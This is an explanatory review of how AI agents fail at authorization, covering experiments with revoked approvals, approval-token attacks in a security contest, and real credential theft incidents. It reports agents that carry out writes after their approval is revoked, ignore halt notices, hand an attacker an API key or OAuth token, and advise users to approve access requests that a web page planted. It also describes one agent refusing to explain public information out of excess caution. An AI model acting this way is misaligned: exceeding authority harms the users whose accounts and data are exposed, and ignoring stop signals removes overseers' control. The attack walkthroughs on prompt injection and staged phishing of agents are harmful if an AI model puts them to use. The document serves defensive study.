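A rejection at the service doesn't always end the attack. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent told the user in its final answer to approve the access review. If she follows this advice, she presses the button herself, and the service has no basis for rejecting the approval. Hossen recommends that the service tell the user directly about the rejection and that developers assume the agent's summary may contain the attacker's text.

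### Who writes the envelope when the task is vague

Hossen wrote some of the envelopes by hand alongside the task. He generated the others with a short program that recognized the wording of the two legitimate tasks and returned an empty list for every other sentence. The 73 successful control runs therefore provide little evidence about tasks that users phrase in their own words.

Most people don't phrase requests as lists of permissions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which leaves out the spending limit, the acceptable airports, whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket, and who may see the traveler's identity documents. Under Hossen's rule, any detail missing from the task stays out of the envelope, so the user has to restate her request before the agent can complete the booking. The rule would also reject a webhook address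 from a legitimate setup guide. Hossen accepts this drawback but doesn't measure it, because every webhook address in the test guides was the attacker's.

*MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safety checks for agents that operate phones, proposes a looser rule under which content the agent reads during a task may fill in a missing detail but may not add an operation. For example, an agent can take an event's address from a booking confirmation. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the user's itinerary to a stranger, the agent should refuse, because the user never asked for that disclosure.

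This rule is more convenient than Hossen's, but it is hard to apply to the webhook attack. The user asked for setup work, so the address could pass as a missing detail. But *MobileGrail* also holds that a request such as "do what Ella tells you" does not authorize a transfer to Ella's account, and sending billing data to an unknown server looks rather similar. Letting a page supply a restaurant's address is usually harmless, but the user should probably supply any detail that decides who receives money or data.

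Software can also derive the limits from the task. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system in which each service works out for itself which calls a task implies. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Chase's language model translates the request into a formula for the expected payment, and Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi, but it won't accept $101, or $100 to anybody else, without asking the user.

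Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and on 634 calls they had altered to exceed a task. PAuth accepted all the tasks and stopped all the altered calls, but they assume that the user's task is unambiguous. According to Hagverdiyev, the 100 tasks had been reworded, and only 71 of the originals went through without further input from the user. He also notes that a stopped call opens a permission dialog, where a careless user could still approve it.

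*CAPMAS* (2026) describes a text-matching model that reads a request and picks at most 10 of 3,176 tools. On synthetic tasks, it chose exactly the right set for about 91% of requests and gave the rest the wrong set of permissions. Even the right set of tools doesn't determine which account the agent may use them on.

Another approach is to check at each step whether an action helps with the user's task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, cautions that one such system, Task Shield, tests whether an action is relevant and doesn't independently authorize it. Hossen's attack could easily pass a relevance check, because its note makes the approval look like a necessary step toward the summary.

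Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 35 people who didn't work in software to set rules for an agent before a simulated day of errands. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. This group then blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the actions outside the task than people who were asked to approve each action individually.

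*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes translating vague goals into enforceable limits as one of the hardest problems in the field, and outlines three approaches. Software could propose limits in plain language for the user to approve or narrow, which takes effort from the user. An organization could approve templates for common tasks, which gives up flexibility. Researchers could develop a provably correct translation from ordinary language into permissions, but nobody has one yet. Templates seem the most practical choice for repetitive work such as paying a known supplier, where the recipient and usual amount are known in advance.

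### Services that never receive an envelope

Like Hossen's undefended server, a service without an envelope receives a valid session and a properly completed form, and carries out the request. The usual protection against forged web requests doesn't help, because it checks that a request came from the service's own page, and the agent did open that page and press its button.

Human users don't send envelopes, so the service can't reject every request that arrives without one. It needs a way to identify sessions operated by an agent, and a channel for receiving the envelope that web pages can't write to. In Hossen's experiments, the server had both from the start. A company whose agents use its own internal applications could arrange this fairly easily, since it controls both the agents and the applications. An outside service would need an agreed way for agents to identify themselves and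 deliver the envelope.

The user's side can check a webhook without the service's help. The request contains the full address, so software in the agent's browser, or a filter between the agent and the service, can compare it with the task. An access grant is harder to check from outside because the details of the pending request are in the service's own records. PAuth has a similar limit, because a bank that doesn't take part still accepts any transfer that the agent's token covers.

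Hossen notes that if only some forms have the check, a page can steer the agent toward an unchecked one that achieves much the same thing. For example, if a service checks new access grants but not new webhooks, the attacker can ask for a webhook.

### Approval tokens without their context

A service can cause the same kind of failure by accepting a genuine approval for more than it was meant to cover. Shi and Mou (2026), in *When Approval Becomes Execution*, found an example in a security contest. Contestants tried to make an agent perform forbidden actions in a simulated office by writing task instructions and, optionally, a file of extra guidance called a skill. Shi and Mou do not name the agent's model, but *Scope-Gap Injection* (2026), by another entrant in the contest, identifies it as kimi-k2.5.

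In one attack, an agent requests a confidential document and the document service refuses, but the refusal mentions a field for an approval. The agent then requests access from a separate approval service, names an approver and receives a token. When it repeats its request with the token, the document service returns the document. The token is genuine, since the approval service issued it, but the logs contain no sign that either service checked whether the named approver had the right to allow this particular action.

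Shi and Mou list six facts that a service should check together before it accepts such a token.

| Fact | Question for the document service |
|---|---|
| Requester | Is this the person or agent that received the approval? |
| Approver | May the named approver allow this? |
| Resource | Does the approval cover this document, or only a different one? |
| Action | Does it cover exporting the document, or only reading it? |
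| Destination | May this recipient have the document? |
| Purpose | Is the stated reason sufficient? |

The contest's token recorded some of these facts, such as the approver and a broad type of resource, but it did not meet Santos-Grueiro's condition that an approval match the exact effect. Code can directly compare most of the facts in the table, but not purpose, because the requester writes the reason and a false one can sound ordinary.

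The attack succeeded on three official targets, two that involved reading a document and one that involved exporting it. Shi and Mou then ran 23 further tests on their own copy of the contest software. With the original instructions, the agent obtained and used a token in all 9 runs and completed the exact target action in 8. In the remaining run, it was meant to export a document but instead read it and then opened the access log. Shi and Mou also tested four variants, each with one part of the attack removed, such as the skill file or the businesslike wording. Each variant succeeded in all 3 runs. The other two tests, which didn't involve documents, failed to reproduce the pattern.

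One variant left out any advice to request a token. The agent requested one anyway, so the service's refusal message was probably enough to suggest it. This is some of the better evidence that a structured signal can prompt an agent to act, because the agent saw an empty approval field and tried to fill it. But Shi and Mou didn't compare this refusal with a plain one, or with the same information in a sentence, so the effect of the structure itself is unknown.

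The attacker wrote the task here, so the agent was not misled by a stranger's web page. The closest everyday parallel is an employee who uses an office agent to read a layoff plan that she isn't allowed to see. An agent that questioned her would help, but the document service is a better place for the fix because it also has to protect the plan from people and ordinary programs. Shi and Mou recommend binding each token to the facts in the table, but did not test this defense.

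### Login checks and commercial services

Hossen's server had no login step, treated every request from the agent's browser as the user's, and didn't ask for a password or a second confirmation when the agent approved access. This resembles a commercial service that relies on an existing session at its consent screen. Other services may ask for a password or passkey again, or require an administrator's consent for sensitive permissions. The 73 completed attacks don't show how often an agent would get past these checks.

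An extra login step could stop the agent or bring the user back to decide for herself, but it could also fail. Hossen cites a published attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in which text in a public comment led the agent to read a one-time password in the user's mailbox and post it online. A code sent by email is therefore weak protection if the agent can read the email. A confirmation on a separate device should be harder for the agent to supply, but the user who makes the decision may have just read the agent's advice to approve.

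The test pages were simpler than commercial ones in other respects. The consent page had no decline button, and it displayed an invented code where a real service would name the permission. Hossen's server stopped after recording an approval or registration, without issuing an access token or delivering billing events. The experiment therefore measured whether the agent gave the approval or completed the registration, not what an attacker could take afterwards.

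Shi and Mou's results depend even more on how the test services were built. IJCAI (2026), the AI conference that hosted the contest, describes the services as mock versions and counts an attack as successful if the agent's log contains the required service calls. The contest drew on *SeClaw* (2026), a method in which AI agents build test tasks and mock services from a list of security risks, and people help review them. A service built this way may include a flaw for the sake of the test, so the contest can't establish how common the flaw is in real document systems. The owner of a real system can check for the flaw without an AI agent by requesting approval for one document and presenting the resulting token for another.

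## Experiments with withdrawn or outdated approvals

In a case from Santos-Grueiro, given here with invented times, an agent reads the only approval for a software release at 10:00, then builds and tests the release. The owner revokes the approval at 10:04, and the agent publishes the release at 10:06. As in the earlier example of the website release, a publishing service that checks only the files and their destination still publishes the release. This error requires neither an attacker nor a forged record. The agent could prevent it by rereading the approval at 10:05. The approval service could also notify the agent, or the publishing service could check the approval as it publishes.

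The gap can be much shorter than six minutes. Desktop agents work from screenshots, and *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) points out that the time between screenshot and click is at least as long as the model takes to answer. If an attacker's window opens in that time, it can receive a click meant for something else. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines the same problem in browsers, where a page can change after the agent chooses a button but before it clicks.

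### Seventeen advisories for deployed agents

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories to see how approvals fail in real products. They cover the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine. The vendors have fixed all 17 faults. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, and the product did something the approval had never covered.

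| Product | What the user approved | What the product could run | Change after approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A script | The same script with new content | Yes |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | That action, after the owner had tightened the policy | Yes |
| Cursor | An entry for a tool server | A command that somebody later edited into the entry | Yes |
| Cursor | A command shown in a dialog | The command with arguments that the dialog hid | No |
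| OpenClaw | One exact command | The same program with other arguments | No |
| Claude Code | A plugin at one exact version | The latest code on a branch with the same name | No |

Rechecking the approval just before acting would not have fixed most of the twelve. For example, when an OpenClaw user permanently allowed one exact command, the product didn't save the command's arguments, so a later check had no arguments to compare against. Seven of the 17 fixes made the product record more about an approval or show the user more before she gave it.

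Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro left out related faults such as forged approvals, so the split of twelve to five is a poor guide to agents in general. He also found the weakness in software for building agents. The approval feature in LangChain, a popular open-source library, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, both run a tool call once somebody has approved it, without rechecking the approval or the state of the resource. OpenAI's equivalent library looks up the decision when the tool runs and ties it to a fingerprint of the call's arguments, which should catch an altered call.

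### How often agents looked again

Santos-Grueiro then measured what agents do when their authority changes partway through a task. He gave five models 18 tasks on local test services. The prompt allowed agents to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparation step or write, the test software withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions.

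In some runs, the agent received no notice of the change. In others, a factual notice came with the result of the preparation step. In a third set, the agent could check the current status with a tool but had to decide to use it. The services did not check authority themselves, and the table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs with a status query after the change |
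|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused many of the requests under a cybersecurity policy.

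The "no signal" column makes the agents look more careless than they were, because in 22 of each model's 36 runs the agent's ordinary tools could not reveal the change, such as a withdrawn approval or a cancelled branch of the work. The other 14 runs are a fairer test, since a second read would have revealed it. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of these 14 runs with an unauthorized change, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Claude Fable 5 did so in 6 of the 11 runs that its provider answered.

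A notice nearly eliminated the problem for the three strongest models. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol queried it in almost every run, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Qwen never queried it and did no better than before.

These results give some support to the claim that agents act on structured authority signals without question. Most of the agents relied on what they had read earlier, despite being told in the prompt that permission might lapse. But every run used structured records, so the experiment can't show whether an approval written as an ordinary sentence would have made the agents more careful.

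In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro showed the models a prepared action along with the result of a validity check, and they could only commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 actions that the check had marked invalid. Gemma and Claude Sonnet 5.5 committed none, and GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4. But GPT-5.6 Sol also aborted all 54 valid actions, on the grounds that it needed a further check, which the test didn't allow. It had often failed to check again in the service tasks, though, so its caution seems to depend on whether the software draws attention to the approval's validity.

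Ordinary success rates can hide unauthorized changes. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that scores an agent by the final state of the database. When he revoked the permission just before the first change, four of the models went ahead in all 12 of their runs, and every run received full marks. The agents had no way to notice the revocation, so the result concerns the scoring rather than their behavior. A company can't use such scores to tell whether an agent stays within its authority.

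### Coding agents and refused releases

Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks resemble the release example. An OpenHands agent had to fix an old bug in the Python library Requests, test the fix and publish it to production. The instructions named a command for checking the approval's status. They also told the agent to publish to a staging area, which had its own approval, if it lost permission for production.

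In the main test, the owner revoked the production approval after the agent had read it, and nothing alerted the agent. One version of the publishing service checked only that the repository was in the expected state, and it accepted all 12 releases with revoked approvals from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other version also checked the approval. It accepted none of those 12 releases, but accepted all 12 whose approval was still valid. The code passed its tests even in the unauthorized releases, so a reviewer who looked only at the code would have found nothing wrong.

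None of the three models checked the approval's status before first trying to publish to the protected service. After the refusal, they published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. This is good behavior, but the instructions had named staging as the alternative. In the service tasks, the agent had to find the permitted way forward itself. One existed in 42 protected runs per model, of which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 30 and Qwen in 9. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing in the coding tasks, so those runs provide little evidence about how weaker models react to a refusal.

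In LangChain, even a careful model can't prevent the error. The library shows the model the current state when the model requests a write, waits for a person to approve, and then runs the write without calling the model again. In 23 runs, Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the facts behind it during this wait, and LangChain carried out all 28 pending writes without valid authority. With his own check added, the software blocked all 28.

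An agent can also invalidate an approval through its own work. In one test, each of the five models sent two writes in one message, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, but LangChain still made the second. Whether that does any harm depends on the policy. The approvals in these tests covered one exact version of the whole ticket, so the protected service also refused some writes because somebody had changed a field the agent had never read.

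### A check inside the write

Santos-Grueiro's protective software, CommitGate, works with the service that makes the change. In a first step called admission, CommitGate collects signed statements from the services that keep approvals, version numbers and similar records. It looks for one approval that meets all five conditions of commit-time authorization for this exact change. The service making the change then holds a lock on the data while it checks again that the approval is valid and writes the change, so the check and the write form one indivisible step.

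He compared this with a simpler defense in which the agent's software rereads the approval before it sends the write. Rereading stopped the write if the owner had already revoked the approval, but not if she revoked it just after the second read. The full design stopped the write in both cases. These tests used separate approval and ticket services, with the short-lived, single-use reservations described earlier instead of one shared lock.

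Reservations can fail if the system is slow or busy. When reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, about 95% of writes to separate targets finished in time on one cloud machine, and at 300 milliseconds nearly all did. When 16 workers tried to change the same target at once, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start over, because the first write had changed the target's version and their reservations were for the old one.

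CommitGate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer at admission than a purpose-built program that made the same check, and on average it added less than a millisecond to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds. Both programs consulted the approval service, so these figures measure only the delay from CommitGate's general design. Adding CommitGate to a service that currently makes no check would slow it down more.

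The protection works only if the services that issue the statements are honest and never give two approvals the same identifier. The policy must also list every fact that matters to an approval, and no route to the data may bypass the check. When Santos-Grueiro fed CommitGate false reports that outdated approvals were current, it accepted the approvals in all three systems he tried. His protected runs had no unauthorized writes, but this is partly true by definition, because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. He reports that a rival paper's reimplementation of his approach let through invalid writes in about 45% of cases, but objects that it used a different policy and a different service.

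### Shortening the gap

An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), tried to reduce the problem from the agent's side. It built TOCTOU-Bench, named for "time-of-check to time-of-use", from 66 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office work. It labeled 56 of the tasks as vulnerable because one tool call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. It then tested three countermeasures with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

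The simplest countermeasure was to have a model rewrite the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The next was a monitor that compared the agent's tool calls with a list of risky pairs, but it detected only 14% of the vulnerable sequences. The last combined two risky calls into one tool, which cut the average time between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

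With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans that Lilienthal and Hong found by hand. The percentages may count only the sequences that the monitor recognized, since 14% of 56 tasks is about eight. If so, most of the vulnerable runs remained vulnerable.

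The shorter gap is the more useful result because an accidental change is much less likely to happen within 0.07 seconds than within 1.7 seconds. But a fused tool that doesn't lock the calendar can still act on an outdated entry, and an attacker who can time the change may still succeed. The fused tool also acts before the model interprets the first result, so it is suitable only when the second call doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

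### Warning the agent or refusing the request

A warning works only if it arrives in time, identifies what has changed, and leads the model to stop. Santos-Grueiro's notices usually met these conditions with the strongest models. Other experiments show that a warning can easily fail to meet one of them.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, stored a revoked policy and its replacement in an agent's memory, asked an ordinary question, and let the agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. For example, the old policy might let one reviewer approve a deployment, while the new one forbids it. Two of the memory setups they tested returned both policies, with the revoked one ranked first. The memory software had marked the old policy as revoked, but the model received only its text. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

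A line in the prompt telling the agent to disregard superseded policies reduced this only to 37.2%, probably because the warning didn't specify which policy was superseded, so the agent had to guess. When the memory software withheld records marked as revoked, no agent took the unsafe action. One of the two setups was mem0, a product that withholds such records by default. Shen and colleagues had switched that filter off, so the 43.1% is not an estimate for mem0 with its default settings.

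Agents can also ignore a clear warning. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent agents a notice to halt while they were running a harmless health check on a server. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept working in all 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared at the end of a command's output, but always acknowledged it when it arrived as a message in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs on the same setup. The models are old and the samples small, and Santos-Grueiro's better results may come from newer models or from stating the rule in the prompt. Munirathinam also had the surrounding software end the agent's loop when the notice appeared, which worked in all 120 runs.

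Protection therefore has to come from refusing the action, because a refusal doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. A warning can still improve what the agent does next. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested agents whose safety steps, such as scanning a file before uploading it, had failed. In 68 runs, the agent kept planning the unprotected action after genuine feedback that the protection was missing. In a separate test, a check at the moment of action prevented every such violation across 576 scheduled runs, while 97 occurred without it. Some agents also finished more of their work when the refusal came with help in finding a safe alternative. When a service had failed, this help raised the share of tasks that one DeepSeek model completed with protection intact by 22 percentage points.

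### How long withdrawn authority keeps working

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the control features of six agent frameworks using small programs that contained no language model. In all six, he found a setup in which an action took effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. The usual cause was a tool running on a separate thread, which the cancellation did not reach. In the five frameworks that could pause for approval before execution, one action could be held while another from the same step went ahead, so a later rejection came too late to stop the second one. An external gate that every action had to pass blocked the violations he measured and added about a millisecond per write.

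Work that an agent has already handed to another service is harder to stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a user who cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the agent's process end. But a queue at another company has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker process there can still carry out the request. In their small test suite, which involved no outside providers, such late actions went through when the task was only cancelled, and also when the authority was retired at its source but the receiving service wasn't told to refuse it. They failed only when the receiving service had its own block in place. If a service can't report what it still has pending, Zhu and Wang classify the outcome as indeterminate rather than assume the work has stopped.

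*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a prototype that checks for revocations before it acts. It holds the powerful cloud credentials and issues a temporary one to carry out each approved change. The prototype checks a central service every five seconds for revocations of its outstanding approvals, so a revocation can go unnoticed for about five seconds. If it can't reach the service, it refuses everything once the last response it received is five seconds old. But a revocation doesn't cancel a temporary credential already issued, and on Amazon's cloud such a credential lasts at least 900 seconds.

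A faster agent can do more during the revocation window. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) removes this dependence by limiting the number of uses. If each credential works for only *n* actions, the agent can carry out at most *n* after a revocation, however fast it is. An agent that acts every two seconds could complete up to 450 actions with a 900-second credential, but only 10 if the credential also stopped working after 10 uses. However, the agent would then have to request a new credential after every tenth action, even when nobody has revoked anything.

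## Incidents with stolen, leaked and exposed credentials

In the incidents below, the wrong person used credentials that were still valid, whereas in the experiments with withdrawn approvals, the owner had ended the agent's authority. Reports of such incidents often conflate three different events. A service may accept a stolen token as it would any valid one. An attacker may run an agent that finds credentials and uses them. Or a user's own agent may follow an attacker's instructions and hand over the credentials it holds. Only the third involves an agent misjudging whose wishes it is serving, so many of these incidents provide little evidence about how readily agents trust authority signals.

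### Tokens stolen from AI tools

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, by granting it OAuth tokens. In August 2025, attackers obtained these tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, published by Google's threat analysts, that from at least August 8 to August 18 the attackers exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and other credentials. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organizations, some of which may not have lost data.

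Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were valid and covered the data. Larsen and colleagues do not attribute the theft to a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. In the thefts they describe, the attackers sent the queries themselves, so Drift's language model was not involved. Some queries came from rented servers and others through Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address. Salesforce could have refused these queries if it had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's IP addresses, or if each token had been tied to its intended holder.

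A limit on the volume of data retrieved might also have helped. In a similar theft, attackers used tokens from Klue, another sales tool, to query its customers' Salesforce data. VPNCentral's *Salesforce Disables Klue Battlecards App After OAuth Token Abuse* reports that the security company ReliaQuest thought the activity looked more like bulk retrieval than the tool's normal traffic. Shorter sessions, which Larsen and colleagues recommend, would probably have helped less in the Drift case, because the attackers also held refresh tokens.

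Revoking stolen tokens requires knowing which ones the attackers have. Eight days after the Drift revocation, Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection. They had used those tokens on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

The same problem delayed the response to a breach at Vercel, a web-hosting company, in 2026. The breach began at Context.ai, which offered an AI Office Suite whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai reports in *Security Update* (2026) that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Attackers broke into Context.ai's servers and appear to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) reports that they took over the employee's Google and then Vercel accounts, and eventually read settings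 that customers had stored with Vercel. These settings could include database passwords and API keys.

In March, Context.ai had found the break-in and shut down the affected servers. It learned in April, partly from Vercel, that the attackers had probably also copied tokens. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens already copied from it, because another company's service, in this case Google's, decides whether to accept them.

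Vercel could have closed the route earlier by preventing employees from granting such broad access to outside applications. Its customers could have limited the damage by marking their secrets as "sensitive", an option that stops anyone from reading the values later. The attackers read only values that were not marked this way. Vercel cites the attackers' speed as a sign of their skill but gives no timings. Trend Micro, a security company, dates the original malware infection at Context.ai to about February, so the whole sequence may have taken weeks.

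Composio stores its customers' credentials for services such as GitHub and Gmail so that their agents can call them, and it therefore holds many more tokens than a single application does. Composio (2026) reports that on May 21, 2026, attackers took control of an internal agentic tool that monitored the company's systems. From there they gained wider access and ran their own code in the environment that executes customers' tool calls. Composio's list of leaked connections has 5,001 entries for GitHub and about 40 for other services. The attackers probably also reached a cache containing 5,241 of Composio's own API keys.

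The attackers entered Composio through the agentic tool, then used the stored tokens to get into other accounts. Composio also found that they had stolen some employees' Gmail tokens and used them to enter secondary systems that sign people in through an emailed link. A token for reading mail can therefore give an attacker access to every system that accepts access to the mailbox as proof of identity.

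Composio advised customers to check about eight hours of their GitHub activity from the day of the attack. Cancelling the credentials took much longer. Two days later, Composio began deleting every API key that customers had created before the night of May 22, which broke any customer's product that still used an old key. It could not revoke some connections, which it put at under 5% of the total. In some cases Google refused to revoke a token but continued to accept it. For most connections that used an API key instead of OAuth, the end user also had to replace the key at the service concerned.

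Some of those end users may never have heard of Composio. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026), for example, told the customers of one agent product that the product had used Composio to reach their data and that the breach affected some of their GitHub tokens. Composio also restricted existing API keys to IP addresses that each customer had recently used. This made stolen keys much less useful but locked out legitimate customers whose addresses had changed. Composio later began storing its keys as hashes, which a thief cannot use as keys.

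### Attackers' agents that find and use credentials

In these thefts, the attackers did not need an agent to use the tokens. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source program in which language-model agents carry out security tests, to search public code on GitHub for application secrets. An application secret is a password that a program uses to sign in as itself. Developers sometimes leave one in their code by mistake, and anyone who finds it can sign in as that program.

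In one case, an agent found such a secret and signed in to the affected organization's Microsoft cloud as the application. Five minutes after starting its search, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service for storing secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) adds that a batch of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface. About 28 seconds later, without human help, the agent sent requests in the correct version, and they succeeded.

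Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five minutes come from one observed case and are not an average. Help Net Security attributes the case to the software ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

The cloud service accepted the secret because it was genuine and nobody had revoked it. Deleting it from the code would not have been enough, because Git keeps earlier versions of the code. The owner had to revoke the secret before an attacker used it. According to Infobae, Microsoft recommends managed identities, which let an application sign in without a secret for developers to store, and giving each application only the permissions it needs. An application without permission to read the key store could not have exposed the store's contents, even if the application's secret was public.

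Help Net Security reports that GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, tested how easily an agent finds them. GitGuardian's researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository and gave an ARTEX agent ordinary command-line tools but no dedicated secret scanner. Some prompts asked for exposed secrets, and others asked only for a security assessment of the repository. Whenever the agent investigated, it began searching within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of the nine credentials. One was an access key for Amazon's cloud that a developer had supposedly removed in the next change to the code.

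The model then declined to use the credentials it had found. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that agents act on credentials without question, but it isn't clear why the model stopped. It may have recognized the task as an attack, rather than doubted that the credentials were meant for it. The agent in Microsoft's case went ahead, so the owner of a leaked secret can't count on an agent refusing to use it just because a model refused in one test.

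In a much larger attack in October 2026, the attackers already had the credentials of several cloud applications, obtained from the software company ConnectWise. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0940 and considers it aligned with the Chinese state. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the group used the credentials to try to sign in at more than 2,250 organizations. With four of them, its AI agents made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes. No user had to be present, because the credentials belonged to applications. How the group stole them is unknown.

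The group also made more than 151,000 attempts to guess the passwords of 327 accounts. All the attempts failed, mostly because the accounts locked. Account lockouts did not stop the stolen credentials, which were correct at the first attempt. Huntress, a security company, found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 organizations, and sign-ins succeeded at more than 300 of them. In one organization, an application gave itself the highest administrator role, and the attackers created new secrets that would last until 2028. Cancelling only the original credential would have left those secrets working.

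The agents' judgment may not have contributed much to the speed. Huntress saw the sign-ins move through the organizations in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested "a script working from a target list". An ordinary script can try a valid credential in many places just as quickly as an agent. An agent contributes more when a step fails unexpectedly, as in the Key Vault case. ARTEX can use any AI model, so an attacker can switch models if one refuses to continue.

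Agents can also shorten the preparation for an attack. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google observed an attacker using an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers did not consider this fully autonomous hacking, because the agents mainly coordinated existing tools. Amazon's cloud division observed a campaign in which attackers stole keys for AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys, according to a second-hand account in *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*.

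### Users' own agents that hand over credentials

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). A METR researcher ran agents on a personal cloud machine and controlled them through a web page that required a Google sign-in. An AI had written much of the page's code, and a bug in that code silently disabled the sign-in, so anyone on the internet could open the page for several days. The attacker found the page, asked an agent for the API key it used to call its model, and obtained it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which METR had received for free.

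In METR's case, the agent was misled into giving the key to an attacker who was using the page, and the model provider then accepted the key from the attacker. The agent had little chance of recognizing the attacker, because the request came through its user's normal channel. It could still have refused to reveal the key to anyone, since a user seldom needs to read a key in a chat. A sign-in check that blocked all visitors when it failed would have prevented the theft, as would storing the key where the agent's software could use it but the model could not read it. A spending limit would have reduced the loss, but METR could not set one on that type of key.

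A working sign-in check doesn't protect the agent if an attacker has taken over the user's account. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested this for Okta, a company that sells identity management. They gave an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 full access to a computer, including the store where Apple's operating system keeps passwords and tokens. The user controlled the agent through the messaging service Telegram, and they assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account.

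The testers asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but not to put it in the chat, because that would be a security risk. The agent agreed and displayed the token only on the computer's screen. After a reset erased this exchange from its context, it sent a screenshot containing the token to the chat. Telegram's software had verified that the sender controlled the account, and the agent treated that control as the user's authority. This is a clear example of an agent relying on a structured signal for more than it can prove. The testers worked in stages because they expected the agent to resist a direct request for the token. Kirk told IT Brew, in *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, that an attacker has to work "long and slow", which does not fit well with the claim that agents act quickly and without question.

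Kirk and Daly's other tests had mixed results. In one, an agent sent a refresh token for a test Gmail account and immediately warned that the user should revoke it. Agents running on Claude models often noticed suspicious requests, especially repeated ones, and one refused to write code that would have exposed the credentials in its context. Another agent became so cautious that it wouldn't explain how a session token was stored, although that information was public.

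In one of the failures, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could retrieve a Wi-Fi password from the computer's password store and send it to the attacker without a new approval, because the user had once chosen "always allow" for certain items in the store. The operating system enforced that choice correctly, but the user had made it before an attacker controlled the agent.

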